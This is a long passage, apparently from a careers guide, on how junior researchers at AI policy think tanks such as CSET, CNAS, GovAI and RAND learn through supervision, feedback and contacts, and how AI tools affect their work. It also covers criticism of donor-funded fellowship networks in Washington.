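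Writing for the press can also tempt a researcher to go beyond the evidence. In the report, McFaul and his co-authors say it is unclear whether Beijing's policy caused the trends they found, and that their data may not represent all of the army's AI purchases. In Foreign Policy, McFaul and Bresnick wrote that their data left little doubt that military-civil fusion was "no longer an aspiration in Beijing". The two statements are compatible, since civilian companies could be selling to the army for reasons unrelated to the policy. But someone who read only the article would be much more confident than someone who read the report. Editors like firm claims, so a junior author has to learn which qualifications a short article can omit without becoming wrong.

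Journalists also help researchers by asking why their work matters and how they know their claims are true. A researcher who can't answer in a couple of sentences probably has more thinking to do. It is tempting to accept every invitation, even on subjects the researcher has barely followed.

The project also led to a conference where the main speaker was John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China. In an account written for its supporters, CSET says the report informed congressional oversight of chip exports, but it doesn't explain who used the report or what they did differently. The conference suggests that the findings reached people with power, but it is weaker evidence that they changed a decision.

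### How good research fails

Research can fail because it is wrong or because nobody can follow it, and university courses prepare people to avoid both. A think tank report can be accurate and clear and still fail. Its subject may be unimportant, or important but irrelevant to any important decision. Even if the report is relevant, the official making the decision may never see it, or may receive it in a form she can't use, such as 60 pages when she needed two.

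A report can also arrive too late. This is common because think tanks take months to edit and publish, clients are slow to respond, and classified material needs clearance. The most recent contracts in the China report were about eight months old when it came out, which didn't matter much because the army's suppliers change slowly. Delay mattered more for export controls. Around the end of 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia and other American chipmakers sell a powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. McFaul and Bresnick had apparently already argued against relaxing the controls in a short article for The Hill. CSET's fuller case for limiting Chinese access to American computing power, which used the army's purchasing documents, followed only in April 2026, according to the list on CSET's page about McFaul. That was too late for the H200 decision, which only the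 short article had a chance to influence, but the fuller case could still influence Congress or a later decision about a newer chip.

A junior researcher can do something about most of these failures. Accuracy and clarity are largely up to the author. Authors also decide when to stop reading and start writing, and many put off writing. They have less control over how long a director takes to comment on the draft, which can be six weeks. Senior people at think tanks spend a lot of time raising money and meeting people, so unfinished drafts tend to wait. A junior researcher can shorten the wait by sending a five-page section with two specific questions instead of a complete draft with none.

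Presentation matters more than many new researchers expect. A senior defence researcher produced a study of American and Chinese military strength that a Pentagon official found useful but hard to read. The researcher brought in a graphic designer for a second version, and staff in the Pentagon and Congress soon began passing it around.

Research also goes wrong when researchers write without talking to anyone outside the think tank, or let a funder's interests shape their conclusions. Talking to officials early helps with the first problem, since an official can quickly point out that a recommendation is illegal or that the agency has already tried it. Funder influence is harder for outsiders to detect. CSET lists Nvidia among its smaller donors, with a gift of under $15,000, and CSET's researchers still argued publicly against relaxing controls on advanced chips. That is reassuring, but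 it is weak evidence of independence because the gift was so small.

### Scheduling, events and budgets

Research is only part of most junior jobs, and at CNAS it may be the smaller part. CNAS lists about 30 duties for its research assistant or associate in technology policy. By a rough count, eight of them are research or writing for publication. The others include:

- managing project budgets and timelines
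- scheduling meetings, setting agendas and taking notes
- planning research trips in detail
- arranging venues, catering and invitations for events
- maintaining contact lists and helping with donors
- running the programme's web pages, email campaigns and social media
- drafting grant applications and the reports that funders require
- editing colleagues' papers and keeping them to deadlines
- interviewing candidates for internships and jobs

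A list of duties doesn't show how long each one takes, so 30 minutes of catering counts as much here as three months of fieldwork. Still, applicants should expect administrative work. CNAS asks for "administrative" skills before research skills in the first paragraph of its advertisement, and requires a willingness to do administrative work. The Council on Foreign Relations has asked research associates to answer a senior fellow's phone, book travel and prepare expense claims.

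CSET's posting lists mostly research, writing and presenting. Its analysts also help with grant proposals and reports to funders, and join internal working groups, but the posting doesn't mention travel bookings, budgets or catering. A CSET analyst and a CNAS assistant could therefore spend their weeks very differently despite their similar titles, perhaps partly because the CNAS assistant supports a small programme that runs its own events and publicity.

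Some of this work is good preparation for government, where even fairly senior analysts spend much of their time preparing other people to speak and decide. They write meeting notes, talking points and speeches. A junior researcher does similar work when they brief a think tank director before a difficult meeting and then send round a clear account of what everyone agreed to do.

Events can teach process knowledge, which is knowing who has the authority to make a government decision, who must agree, and when. Suppose an assistant has one seat left at a roundtable on selling American AI chips to the Gulf states, and must choose between an official who licenses exports, a diplomat who deals with the region, and a congressional aide whose boss wants to block the sales. Choosing well requires knowing what each of them can do about the sales. The discussion at the roundtable may provide half the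 material for the report.

Much of the rest, such as ordering lunch for workshops, has little training value after the first few times. Grant reports fall in between, because writing them teaches a junior researcher what funders pay for and how to account for the money, which will be useful to anyone who later runs a project. An applicant who wants to write should ask what the previous assistant published and how many events that person ran in the same year.

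### Whose name goes on the work

Junior researchers get very different amounts of credit for similar work. CSET says its analysts are often first authors. The China report lists McFaul before Bresnick and Chou, which is neither alphabetical order nor order of seniority, so he probably did the largest share of the work. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* lists its names alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what.

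The CNAS report shows how quickly a junior researcher can move from the acknowledgements to co-authorship. Its co-authors included Janet Egan, deputy director of the technology programme; Caleb Withers, a research associate who had been a policy analyst in the New Zealand government; and Spencer Michaels, who had a bachelor's degree and had been an intern at CNAS. A CNAS report from July 2025 lists Michaels only in the acknowledgements, among colleagues who contributed research, editing and design. When he became a co-author four months later, he was an independent researcher working with the programme.

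On the November report, four other people were in the position Michaels had held in July. Egan and colleagues thank them together for "research, editorial, and design contributions", so an outsider can't tell whether a given person drafted a chapter or laid out the pages.

At some think tanks, interns and research assistants mainly draft articles that appear under a senior scholar's name, with no mention of their own work. A newspaper is more likely to accept an article by a former ambassador than by her assistant, and the byline is fair if the ideas are hers and she revises the draft heavily. In government, too, ministers and generals rarely write their own speeches, so many offices want an assistant who can write convincingly in someone else's voice.

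But if the assistant found the evidence and worked out the argument, the byline misleads readers about whose judgement they are trusting. It also leaves the assistant with only the scholar's word as proof of their work for a future employer. An assistant who only argues for someone else's conclusions also gets little practice at reaching their own.

CNAS's posting includes writing or co-writing reports and publishing opinion articles, so the centre at least advertises the chance of a byline. Applicants can check whether any think tank credits junior staff by looking through its last dozen reports for authors with "assistant", "associate" or "analyst" in their titles. Finding out how often junior staff draft work without being named is much harder, because the published article doesn't show it. The most reliable way is to ask a former employee.

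## How supervision and feedback turn the work into training

A junior researcher can spend a year checking spreadsheets and booking rooms without getting much better at policy research. The same tasks can be good training if the researcher also sees an expert at work, does part of the real job, gets corrections and then takes on a larger part. Craftspeople have long learned their trades this way, and research on apprenticeship helps explain why junior researchers in similar jobs at two think tanks can learn very different amounts.

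### What makes a job an apprenticeship

*Cognitive Apprenticeship* (Collins, Brown and Newman, 1986) describes apprenticeship from the teacher's side, relying heavily on the anthropologist Jean Lave's study of a tailoring shop in West Africa. First the apprentice watches the master do the task (modelling). Then the apprentice tries it under the master's guidance (coaching), with reminders and help on the parts that are still too hard (scaffolding). As the apprentice improves, the master helps less (fading). Watching matters more than one might expect because it gives apprentices an idea of the whole task before they attempt it, so they can make sense of corrections and later judge their own work against the master's.

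Policy research is harder to learn by watching than a craft like tailoring. An apprentice tailor can see how the master cuts the cloth and whether the trousers fit. When a director deletes a recommendation from a draft, the assistant can't see why. The agency might not have the power to do it, or an important senator might hate the idea. Collins and colleagues wanted teachers of subjects like writing to show students this kind of thinking, for instance by taking turns with them at the same problem and comparing the results. A director and an assistant could each write the first page of the same policy memo and then discuss the differences. This would take perhaps an hour and would probably teach the assistant more than several drafts returned with tracked changes and no discussion.

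Lave (2015), in *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice*, argues that people learn a trade by taking part in its real work, starting with minor tasks. In her view, masters seldom instruct apprentices directly, and their main contribution is to give apprentices access to the work. She describes a training programme for supermarket butchers that failed to do this. Managers put the apprentices on the meat-wrapping machine, where they were most useful, but it was in a different room from the skilled butchers, so the apprentices couldn't watch them cut meat.

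Lave and Etienne Wenger tell more of this story in their book, which Artyom excerpts at length in *Stories from "Situated Learning"*. An apprentice who wrapped meat competently stayed at the machine until a newer apprentice arrived, which could take years. One apprentice was scared even to go into the cutting room because he had no idea what to do there. A research assistant who is very good at organising workshops runs much the same risk of being kept on that task.

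Lave probably underestimates how much direct feedback a policy researcher needs. She notes that apprentices get little praise or blame because their progress is visible in the work itself. A tailor's apprentice can see whether a pair of trousers is well made, but an official who ignores a memo rarely explains what was wrong with it. Feedback alone isn't enough, though, since an apprentice butcher who only wraps meat could get excellent coaching and still not learn to cut it.

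The order of the tasks matters too. The tailors' apprentices first sewed on buttons and hemmed cuffs, then learned to sew a whole garment, and cut the cloth last. They handled finished clothes before making any, and they made few serious mistakes. In a good staff post, the junior researcher follows a similar order, first checking facts and preparing charts, then drafting sections, and eventually proposing a question. Many training fellowships reverse this order, and the fellow has to choose the question in the first few weeks.

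### Assisting one senior scholar

The oldest arrangement pairs a junior researcher with one expert. Each year the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, selects about 15 final-year undergraduates as junior fellows, who work as research assistants to senior fellows for 10 to 12 months. One of the programmes taking them in 2026–27 covers technology and international affairs. Carnegie says that junior fellows can do research for publications, contribute to congressional testimony and take part in meetings with high-level officials. Many CNAS assistants similarly support a particular fellow or programme director.

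The assistant quickly learns how one good scholar works. They may see her rough notes as well as the published article, hear how she answers a hostile question, and find out why she won't comment on a story she hasn't followed. They also learn to write in her voice. Few junior researchers in other arrangements can watch an expert this closely for this long.

But an assistant with a single supervisor sees only one way of doing things, and may copy her weaknesses along with her strengths. Apprentices in the tailoring shop could watch several masters. Collins and colleagues point out that this helps learners see that there may be several good ways to do a task and that no one person knows everything. Dan Drezner, a political scientist who has held part-time posts at think tanks, felt on at least one occasion that his boss had already decided what a report should conclude and was only checking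 that the analysis agreed. Drezner was experienced enough to notice this, but a 22-year-old in a first job might take it for ordinary editing.

The assistant also gets little practice at choosing questions, because the scholar's agenda comes first. The training depends on the scholar being there. If she leaves for a government job or spends three months on a book tour, which is at least a quarter of Carnegie's term, the assistant may have nobody else who knows the work well enough to correct it.

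### Working in a team

According to CSET's 2026 posting, *Research Analysts*, analysts at the centre report to the lead of a research area, co-author publications under supervision and get guidance on datasets and charts from the data team. CSET's *Data Research Analyst* (2025) describes analysts who belong to the data team but work with a particular line of research, and whose duties include reviewing code and analysis. An analyst can therefore learn statistics from one colleague and how to write for congressional staff from another, and someone who knows the method may catch a mistake before it reaches a reviewer.

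According to a RAND careers brochure, researchers who start at associate level also work as members of project teams, and later lead projects once they become full researchers. This is roughly what Collins and colleagues mean by fading, spread over several years, although many junior researchers at think tanks leave before they lead projects.

The team arrangement is probably the fastest way to learn research methods, because several people correct the work and each knows a different part of it, but a junior researcher may do only a small part of each project. A RAND posting for research assistants on the job board ClearanceJobs lists extracting and merging data, regression analysis, literature reviews, note-taking, coordinating the team and possibly co-authoring reports. Someone who merges datasets for four projects in a row will become very good at it but may never learn why the team chose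 the question or why the client disliked the answer.

CSET reduces this risk by expecting all its analysts to review literature, work with data and write for policymakers. However, it hires people who need little supervision, so new analysts shouldn't expect much guidance, and the quality of their training depends a great deal on the research lead. CSET's *Frontier AI Research Lead* makes supervising, mentoring and coaching other researchers part of the job, along with editing their work for rigour and tone. A candidate could qualify at research fellow level with a graduate degree, some management experience and three years in research and policy analysis. An analyst needs two years' experience, so the lead may be only slightly more experienced. Leads who learned the work recently often remember what was difficult about it, but they have seen fewer reports fail.

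How many colleagues a junior researcher can learn from also depends on how the think tank is organised. CSET's teams often work together. CSIS is closer to a collection of separate programmes, and it once had three teams working on China that sometimes competed for money. A junior researcher at a think tank like this may get comments only from the few colleagues in their own programme, even if the think tank lists many experts on its website.

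### Running an independent project

GovAI's three-month fellowships give junior researchers a whole project from the first day. Fellows spend two weeks choosing a topic, with advice from their supervisor, a research manager and other people at GovAI, and then ten weeks on the research. Research managers collect project suggestions from staff and contacts beforehand, so fellows don't have to think of a topic themselves. The result can be anything from a blog post to a journal article, depending on whom the fellow wants to reach.

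GovAI divides the job of training fellows between a supervisor and a research manager. The supervisor, who may be on GovAI's staff or from its wider network, is primarily responsible for feedback on the work and meets the fellow weekly. The research manager makes sure that fellows set clear goals and deadlines and get help with their projects and job searches. In Washington, each research manager is responsible for about ten fellows in a cohort of about 20 and also meets each of those ten weekly. Research managers keep in touch with the supervisors too, so someone other than the fellow can notice when a supervisor stops responding.

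If each of those meetings took 45 minutes, ten would fill seven and a half hours a week. That is feasible for someone whose main job is the fellowship, though the same person also helps select fellows, recruit supervisors and run events. Research managers in Washington typically earn $105,000 to $150,000, so this support is expensive. Few think tanks could justify the expense for assistants hired mainly to finish reports.

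Alongside fellows' projects, GovAI runs weekly seminars on AI governance, workshops on practical skills, question-and-answer sessions with experts, and work-in-progress meetings where fellows comment on one another's research. The London fellowship has also offered a second track for people who don't want to do traditional research. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* lists past projects that include organising an event, planning communications for a new AI safety organisation and writing a series of policy memos.

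*My reflections on doing a research fellowship* describes what this was like for a lawyer during nine weeks at Pivotal, a similar programme in London. Three or four of the mentors the author wanted were unavailable, and the author found a suitable one only near the start. The author then spent the first three weeks narrowing a broad interest in whether AI companies should be liable for harm, and describes the weekly talks with the mentor as central to this. The research manager wasn't an expert on liability but could tell when the schedule was slipping. Other fellows were useful critics because most of them weren't lawyers, so their confusion showed the author which passages needed explaining.

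The programmes differ mainly in how they divide the feedback:

| Post | Feedback on content | Help with planning | Comments from peers or the wider team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie junior fellow | The senior fellow they assist | Not stated | Not stated |
| CSET Research Analyst | Research lead, plus the data team on data work | Not stated separately | Seminars and internal discussions |
| GovAI three-month fellow | Supervisor, weekly | Research manager, weekly in Washington | Work-in-progress meetings |
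| GovAI Research Scholar | Supervisor, weekly or fortnightly, and a separate mentor | Research manager | Regular work-in-progress sessions |
| IAPS fellow | Mentor, weekly | Fellowship coordinator, weekly | Work-in-progress sessions, for instance weekly |
| Pivotal fellow (one person's account) | Mentor, weekly | Research manager, weekly | Sessions in which three fellows present or share drafts |

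Fellows with their own projects quickly learn to narrow a question, plan their time and ask strangers for help, but they learn less about working for someone else. A fellow can complete the fellowship without having to help finish a colleague's late chapter, satisfy a client or accept a director's decision to drop their favourite finding. They also see less of how an expert works, because the supervisor mostly comments on the fellow's project instead of letting the fellow watch her work on her own.

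IAPS compromises by typically placing fellows in their supervisor's existing work and accepting only a limited number of independent projects in each cohort. Fellows on its research track are still responsible for the analysis and writing of their piece, but it is part of work their supervisor already cares about, so the supervisor has a reason to read it carefully. This approach is also closer to what Lave recommends, but it gives fellows less practice in choosing a topic from scratch.

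The most common problem with these fellowships is that they are too short for proper outside review. Suppose a GovAI fellow wants two experts to read a complete draft, and allows three weeks for reading and two for revisions. The draft has to be ready by the end of week seven, only five weeks after the fellow chose the project. Many will miss that deadline. More than half of the last IAPS cohort extended their fellowships by 4 to 12 weeks, though some may have been waiting for another job to start. At Pivotal, most people finished their projects after the programme ended.

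Fellows can avoid part of the problem by asking for comments before they have a draft. The Pivotal fellow sent outside experts a short document in the first weeks, said what kind of comments would help and promised that it would take 15 to 20 minutes to read. An expert who wouldn't review 40 pages may well agree to read that, and can point out that the question is a dead end while there is still time to change it. GovAI's Research Scholars have a year, which is long enough for a full round of review and a second attempt.

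### Why feedback comes late

All three arrangements depend on senior people having time to read. Shaan, a defence analyst at RAND who has been a policy researcher for eight years, says that think tank teams commonly build up a backlog of unfinished research because their leaders are swamped with networking, fundraising and other duties. Some leaders don't write enough of their own sections, and others don't give enough feedback to the staff who are writing. Either way, one person can delay a nearly finished report that several others are waiting for.

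CSET's job descriptions show that supervisors have many other duties. Of the frontier AI lead's 12 listed duties, only three are mainly about supervising, editing or motivating other researchers. The rest include leading projects, writing, designing data analysis and briefing policymakers. Above the leads, the Director of Analysis is responsible for coaching and managing a team of more than 25, approving projects and running external review. Spending an hour a week with each of 25 people would take up more than half of a 40-hour week. The research leads presumably do most of the routine coaching, which is another reason why an unfilled lead post matters to the analysts below it.

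Late feedback damages the training as well as the publication schedule. An assistant who waits six weeks for comments and spends two weeks revising gets about six rounds of correction in a year, compared with about 17 if the comments take one week. Late comments are also less useful, because by then the assistant has partly forgotten why they structured the argument that way. Events make this worse by taking up the director's time with speaking and the assistant's revision time with tasks such as printing name badges.

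Shaan thinks the only cure is better discipline and time management, with leaders setting aside uninterrupted hours for long publications. This would certainly help, but it seems too hard on the leaders. A director who stops raising money to edit drafts may soon be unable to pay the assistant who writes them. Organisations can also share supervision among more people. GovAI and IAPS pay someone to monitor fellows' progress, and CSET's data team can check an analysis without waiting for the research lead. A senior analyst with three years' experience can catch most of the problems in a new colleague's first draft, and probably learns something by explaining them.

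Peers can also help by pointing out where they can't follow an argument, and they have more time than a director. But they are less likely to know, for example, that the Commerce Department rejected the same proposal two years ago. A research manager who isn't a specialist can press an absent supervisor for comments like that but can't provide them, so a junior researcher still needs a few minutes with someone who knows the subject.

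The timing of the request also matters. Shaan has seen many researchers ask for feedback and then object when it is negative or would take a long time to act on, such as advice to use a different method. That is understandable if the draft is finished and due on Friday, but the same advice is much easier to accept in the second week, when changing the method takes an afternoon.

### When AI does the practice tasks

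Literature searches, data cleaning and first drafts have traditionally been junior work, and AI tools can now do a good deal of all three. The University of Oxford's *Think Tanks*, a guide for students, cites a 2025 survey by On Think Tanks in which 71% of think tanks used AI tools, for communications, administration and fundraising as well as research. The figure is weak evidence of how much research the tools have taken over, since a think tank could count as a user if it used them only for communications.

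CSET used a language model to help sort contract notices for its study of Chinese military suppliers. GovAI gives its staff a budget for AI usage. Shaan says experimenting with language models is one of the things good policy researchers now do.

The job advertisements have changed less. CSET's 2026 posting still lists reviewing literature and building datasets among an analyst's duties, and doesn't list experience with AI tools among the qualifications. This suggests that think tanks still want people for these tasks, though employers often reuse old advertisements. A posting also doesn't show how analysts do the work once hired, or how many jobs a think tank decided not to advertise.

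The pessimistic view is that AI will take over the tasks junior researchers learn from. Reading 50 papers is slow, but it teaches a newcomer which authors disagree, which findings everyone repeats without checking, and what a weak study looks like. Someone who has read only a summary may not notice when it leaves out the paper that matters most. Writing a bad first draft is also useful practice. Collins and colleagues note that inexperienced writers tend to put down whatever they know, while experts organise their ideas around a goal and consider what the reader already believes. A junior researcher who starts from a fluent AI draft can skip that planning without realising it.

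Apprentices have usually provided cheap labour in return for access to the trade. A director who can get a literature review from an AI tool in an hour has less reason to hire an assistant whose reviews will be mediocre for a year. This threatens staff posts more than training fellowships, whose hosts don't depend on the fellows' labour. If junior posts do become scarcer, it will be hard to tell how much AI contributed, because 40% of think tanks in the same 2025 survey were cutting staff due to funding shortages.

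The optimistic view is that much of the work lost to AI was never good training. In a traditional apprenticeship, learners practise whatever the job requires, which Collins and colleagues call one of its great inefficiencies. An analyst learns very little from the five-hundredth contract notice that they hadn't learned by the fiftieth. Leaving that work to a model gives them more time for interviews, for working out which agency could act on a finding, and for choosing the next question. Fellows with twelve weeks could gain even more, because saving three weeks of searching and formatting might leave time for outside review. AI tools can also comment on a draft within minutes instead of six weeks. They could catch a wrong percentage or a confusing paragraph, but they won't know what a Senate aide told the director in conversation.

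Whether AI tools make junior research jobs better or worse training probably depends on supervision. Checking an AI tool's literature review or deciding whether its draft answers the right question is expert work, so junior researchers who do it in their first month need more explanation from a senior colleague than those who start with simpler tasks. But AI tools also let each junior researcher produce more drafts, and the director has no more hours to read them. A think tank could easily end up with faster assistants but a longer queue of drafts and less teaching on each one.

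One sensible approach is to keep a small part of each task for people. Before a model sorts 3,000 contract notices, for example, a new analyst could classify 100 of them by hand, compare the results with the model's and go through the disagreements with a supervisor. In a few days, the analyst would learn what makes a case difficult, and the team would get an error rate to publish with its findings.

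## How contacts and reputation lead to the next job

A hiring manager in a government office can't easily tell how much an assistant learned at a think tank, but she can ask someone she trusts or read what the assistant has published. She may already have met the assistant at an event. Junior researchers also get jobs by answering advertisements, but contacts and reputation can determine whether they hear about a job in time and how closely anyone reads their application.

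### When a senior colleague moves into government

The strongest help usually comes from a sponsor, a senior colleague who actively recommends a junior person for jobs. A mentor only gives advice.

Suppose an assistant spends two years drafting reports for a senior fellow who once worked at the Commerce Department. The senior fellow learns whether his figures are right and how he handles deadlines. Then her party wins the White House and she returns to the department as a deputy assistant secretary. She has to staff an office quickly and would rather hire someone whose work she knows than the most impressive of 200 strangers. If the job is a political appointment, she can put his name forward. If it is a civil service job, he normally has to apply like everyone else, but she can tell him that it is open and what the office needs. Even if she has no job for him, officials in other Washington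 offices will often ask her whether she knows anyone good.

An assistant gets none of these benefits if the supervisor stays in the same job or has a low opinion of the assistant's work. Applicants can look up what a supervisor's last few assistants went on to do, which is probably a better guide than the think tank's name.

Three figures often serve as evidence that think tanks lead to government jobs:

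- Early in the Obama administration, more than 60% of assistant secretaries at the State Department came from think tanks.
- By January 2018, at least 66 employees and alumni of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had joined the Trump administration.
- The Biden administration appointed more than 100 former think tank employees to senior or influential posts.

The original source of the Obama figure is unclear. The State Department has roughly two dozen assistant secretaries, so 60% would be about 15 people. The Week's *State Department higher-ups are mostly political appointees, not foreign service experts* puts political appointees at 51% of officials at that rank or above. Career officials rarely come straight from a think tank, so the 60% figure is hard to reconcile with that share. The two counts may cover different years and ranks, or the 60% figure may include people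 who had only spent a year at a think tank between government jobs.

The Heritage figure may come from a New York Times Magazine story of June 2018 about how the foundation was filling Trump's government, which the Heritage Foundation (2018) publicised. "Alumni" could include someone who left 20 years earlier. ProPublica had found at least eight Heritage staffers on the temporary teams that Trump sent into federal agencies at the start of his first term. That count is consistent with the 66 because it covers only those teams, whose members served for four to eight months.

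The Biden figure seems to be a running tally from early in the administration. Think tanks' announcements give an idea of who it includes. The Brookings Institution celebrated the selection of several of its foreign policy experts, including Hady Amr, who first worked at Brookings in 2006 and became a deputy assistant secretary of state.

All three figures mainly cover senior people, and none is specific to AI. They support the idea that potential sponsors often move into government, but they don't show how many took an assistant with them. Even 100 people would fill only a small share of the roughly 4,000 political jobs a president can fill.

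### Acquaintances who hear of openings

Most people a junior researcher meets outside the think tank will be acquaintances, which sociologists call weak ties. They can't say much about the quality of the researcher's work, but they know things that close colleagues don't, because they work elsewhere.

A research assistant might meet a congressional aide at a briefing on chip exports and send her a one-page summary the next day. A few months later, he tells her about a report relevant to a bill her committee is drafting. When another aide on the committee resigns, she tells him before the job is advertised and explains that the chair wants someone who can read a technical paper. This gives him a few extra days to prepare and helps him choose which of his reports to send. She may also forward his CV, though she would probably not stake her reputation on him.

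Outsiders can offer information in these exchanges. Todd Moss, a former State Department official who founded a think tank on energy poverty, says they often hear what is going on in different agencies before officials do. In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's interview *How to shape policy from outside government*, he describes swapping jokes and information for ten years with people he knew when they were congressional interns, and who now have very influential jobs. An assistant in a one-year post should therefore expect many of these contacts to become useful only after the job has ended.

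Moss advises newcomers to use every meal and happy hour to meet people. This is easier for someone who lives in central Washington and has no children to pick up in the evening. Researchers who work remotely or find parties difficult will hear about fewer jobs, even if they are very capable.

Contacts can also lead employers to pick people like themselves. Moss went to Tufts University and admits that part of him would love to hire Tufts graduates. His think tank now asks applicants three questions and reads the answers without seeing names or CVs. This takes little effort and other small organisations could copy it, although it only helps people who have heard about the job.

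### What a byline is worth

A published report is useful to people who have no sponsor and few contacts. Many employers ask for a writing sample, and a report that went through review and editing shows that the author can finish a project and respond to criticism. People may also find the report without the author contacting them. A congressional aide looking for someone who understands AI chips may read it, invite the author to a briefing and remember the name when a job comes up. A journalist may quote the author, and other journalists may then find the quotation.

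A few good papers on a neglected subject can make someone a recognised expert, though this happens more often to experienced researchers than to assistants. Programmes help by publicising the work. GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (October 2026) presents the projects of that summer's Washington fellows and lists building a "professional profile" among the purposes of the fellowship. A fellow can thus have a public record of policy work within months of starting in the field.

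Moss suggests that a job applicant ask an interviewer who has written for the New York Times what the article was meant to achieve. Some interviewers will describe a call from a senator's staff that led to a change in a bill, and others will admit that nothing happened. Junior researchers should be ready to answer the same question about their own articles. An assistant who can explain who needed a report and what they did with it will probably make a better impression than one with a longer list of titles.

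The most useful work may also never be published. Moss spends most of his policy time on one- and two-page memos for a single official. He keeps them private because publicity could damage the relationship and because he wants the official to own the decision. An assistant who drafts such memos may be learning exactly what government offices need, but can't attach them to an application. Like an assistant who ghostwrites articles, they depend on their supervisor to describe their contribution, so having a sponsor matters even more.

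### Introductions as part of the programme

Training and placement programmes try to give newcomers the contacts that others get by luck. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, traces the idea to his time recruiting for CSET in 2019. He kept meeting people who knew the technology well but seemed too risky to hire because they had no policy experience. He gave them advice and introductions but had few programmes to send them to, he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023).

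Horizon now makes introductions on a larger scale. Its fellows meet dozens of technology policy experts during their training and join a network of more than 100 other fellows and alumni. According to the announcement reprinted by Binghamton University, most get offers from several hosts, partly because they are well prepared and partly because the host doesn't pay their salary. The Career Accelerator offers people at an earlier stage one-to-one mentoring and introductions to hiring managers, according to the La Follette School.

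GovAI fellows have social events and networking happy hours, and staff encourage them to discuss what they might do next. Research managers help with job searches, so GovAI prefers its Washington research managers to already have contacts in technology policy there, typically from at least a year of work in or around the city.

GovAI's help can continue after the fellowship. Research managers may contribute to career support for alumni, maintain the organisation's talent databases and recommend candidates for outside jobs on request. For example, a think tank that needs someone who knows about AI and biological weapons could ask GovAI for names. A manager who has met a fellow weekly for three months can say whether they finish their work, but knows less about the quality of their research than a supervisor does.

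This probably helps most for people who started with no contacts, such as an engineer from Ohio who has never met a congressional aide. It doesn't help the many applicants whom the programmes reject, and it may hurt them slightly if employers stop advertising jobs because GovAI recommends good candidates. Horizon also helps some people outside its fellowship. In roughly its first year it reached a few hundred through campus talks and individual career coaching, and it launched a public careers website in November 2023.

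### Who pays for the network

The best-known criticism of these arrangements is that a few donors pay for the fellowships, some of the think tanks that host fellows, and the help finding a placement. People can then get jobs through a donor's network without competing openly for them.

In October 2023, Politico drew attention to criticism of Open Philanthropy's funding of AI fellows in Washington. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised the report for Fortune. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. The Senate majority leader's three top lieutenants on AI legislation each had a fellow, and a fourth senator, Richard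 Blumenthal, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would draw Congress towards the long-term risks of AI and away from rules that would restrain companies sooner.

Lazzaro calls this influence covert, which is too strong, because Open Philanthropy had published the names and hosts of its first 15 fellows in 2022. The list includes Max Katz, who went to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, one of the three lieutenants. Still, someone meeting Katz in the Senate might not have known who paid him.

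Ten of those 15 fellows went to think tanks, including all four junior fellows. Some already had connections in the field. Krystal Jackson, a junior fellow, joined the CSET project where she had previously been a fellow, and Di Cooke had completed a fellowship at GovAI before she went to CSIS.

The funding was concentrated. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Open Philanthropy had been CSET's main funder. Open Philanthropy also put almost $3 million into the fellowship's first class before Horizon became a separate organisation. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna make many of their gifts, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. RAND received $5.5 million in April 2023 for a new training programme in technology policy and a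 research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023). Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records another $10.5 million in October, partly for the same programme.

Some people have also held roles at several of these organizations. Jason Matheny founded CSET, where Zwetsloot worked, and later became president of RAND, which has hosted Horizon fellows. He also sat on Horizon's board, or its advisory board according to the Examiner. Some of this overlap is to be expected in a young field with few specialists and even fewer donors, and it doesn't show that better candidates lost out.

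A stronger argument is that a host can't fairly compare a free fellow with an ordinary applicant who costs $70,000 a year. That would be true whatever the donor believed. Horizon's defenders can answer that fellows do compete, since well over 1,000 people apply for a few dozen places, and that many hosts couldn't have afforded to hire anyone otherwise. Both points seem right, but much of the competition now takes place at a private nonprofit, before the host sees any candidates.

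Politico then reported in December 2023 on RAND's part in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI. In a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Matheny, Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, raised this together with RAND's Horizon fellows and the money from Open Philanthropy. The letter is partisan and mostly concerns alleged censorship. It wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, though Open Philanthropy did commit $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

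### The replies, and what has changed

RAND defended its role in the executive order as normal think tank work. A spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that RAND researches critical topics and then shares its research, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). Advising the White House is what a think tank is for, but his statement doesn't explain who pays the advisers.

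Zwetsloot replied more directly in November 2023, saying that Open Philanthropy had been hands-off from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. Horizon also refuses money from donors who seem to want a particular policy outcome. He argued that people who have worked at an AI company are sometimes among that company's sharper critics.

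These are reasonable safeguards against a donor giving orders, but a donor may not need to give orders if a programme tends to select people who already share the donor's worries. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows' views vary widely, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. This is some evidence of varied views, though a few essays can't show what most fellows think.

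The Examiner renewed the criticism in about autumn 2025, focusing on Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August he had introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on it, so the connection is unproven. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said it was a conflict of interest for the AI industry to place its staff in Congress. But Horizon's best-known donor is a philanthropist, and Nvidia, a large part of the industry, would lose sales under export controls. The objection is stronger when applied to any donor with strong views paying for people who work on the policies that donor cares about.

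By then Horizon's placements were harder to tie to one party. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows. GovAI now says its Washington programme is committed to bipartisanship and a range of views. These changes make the network less likely to favour one party, but do little about the concentration of funding.

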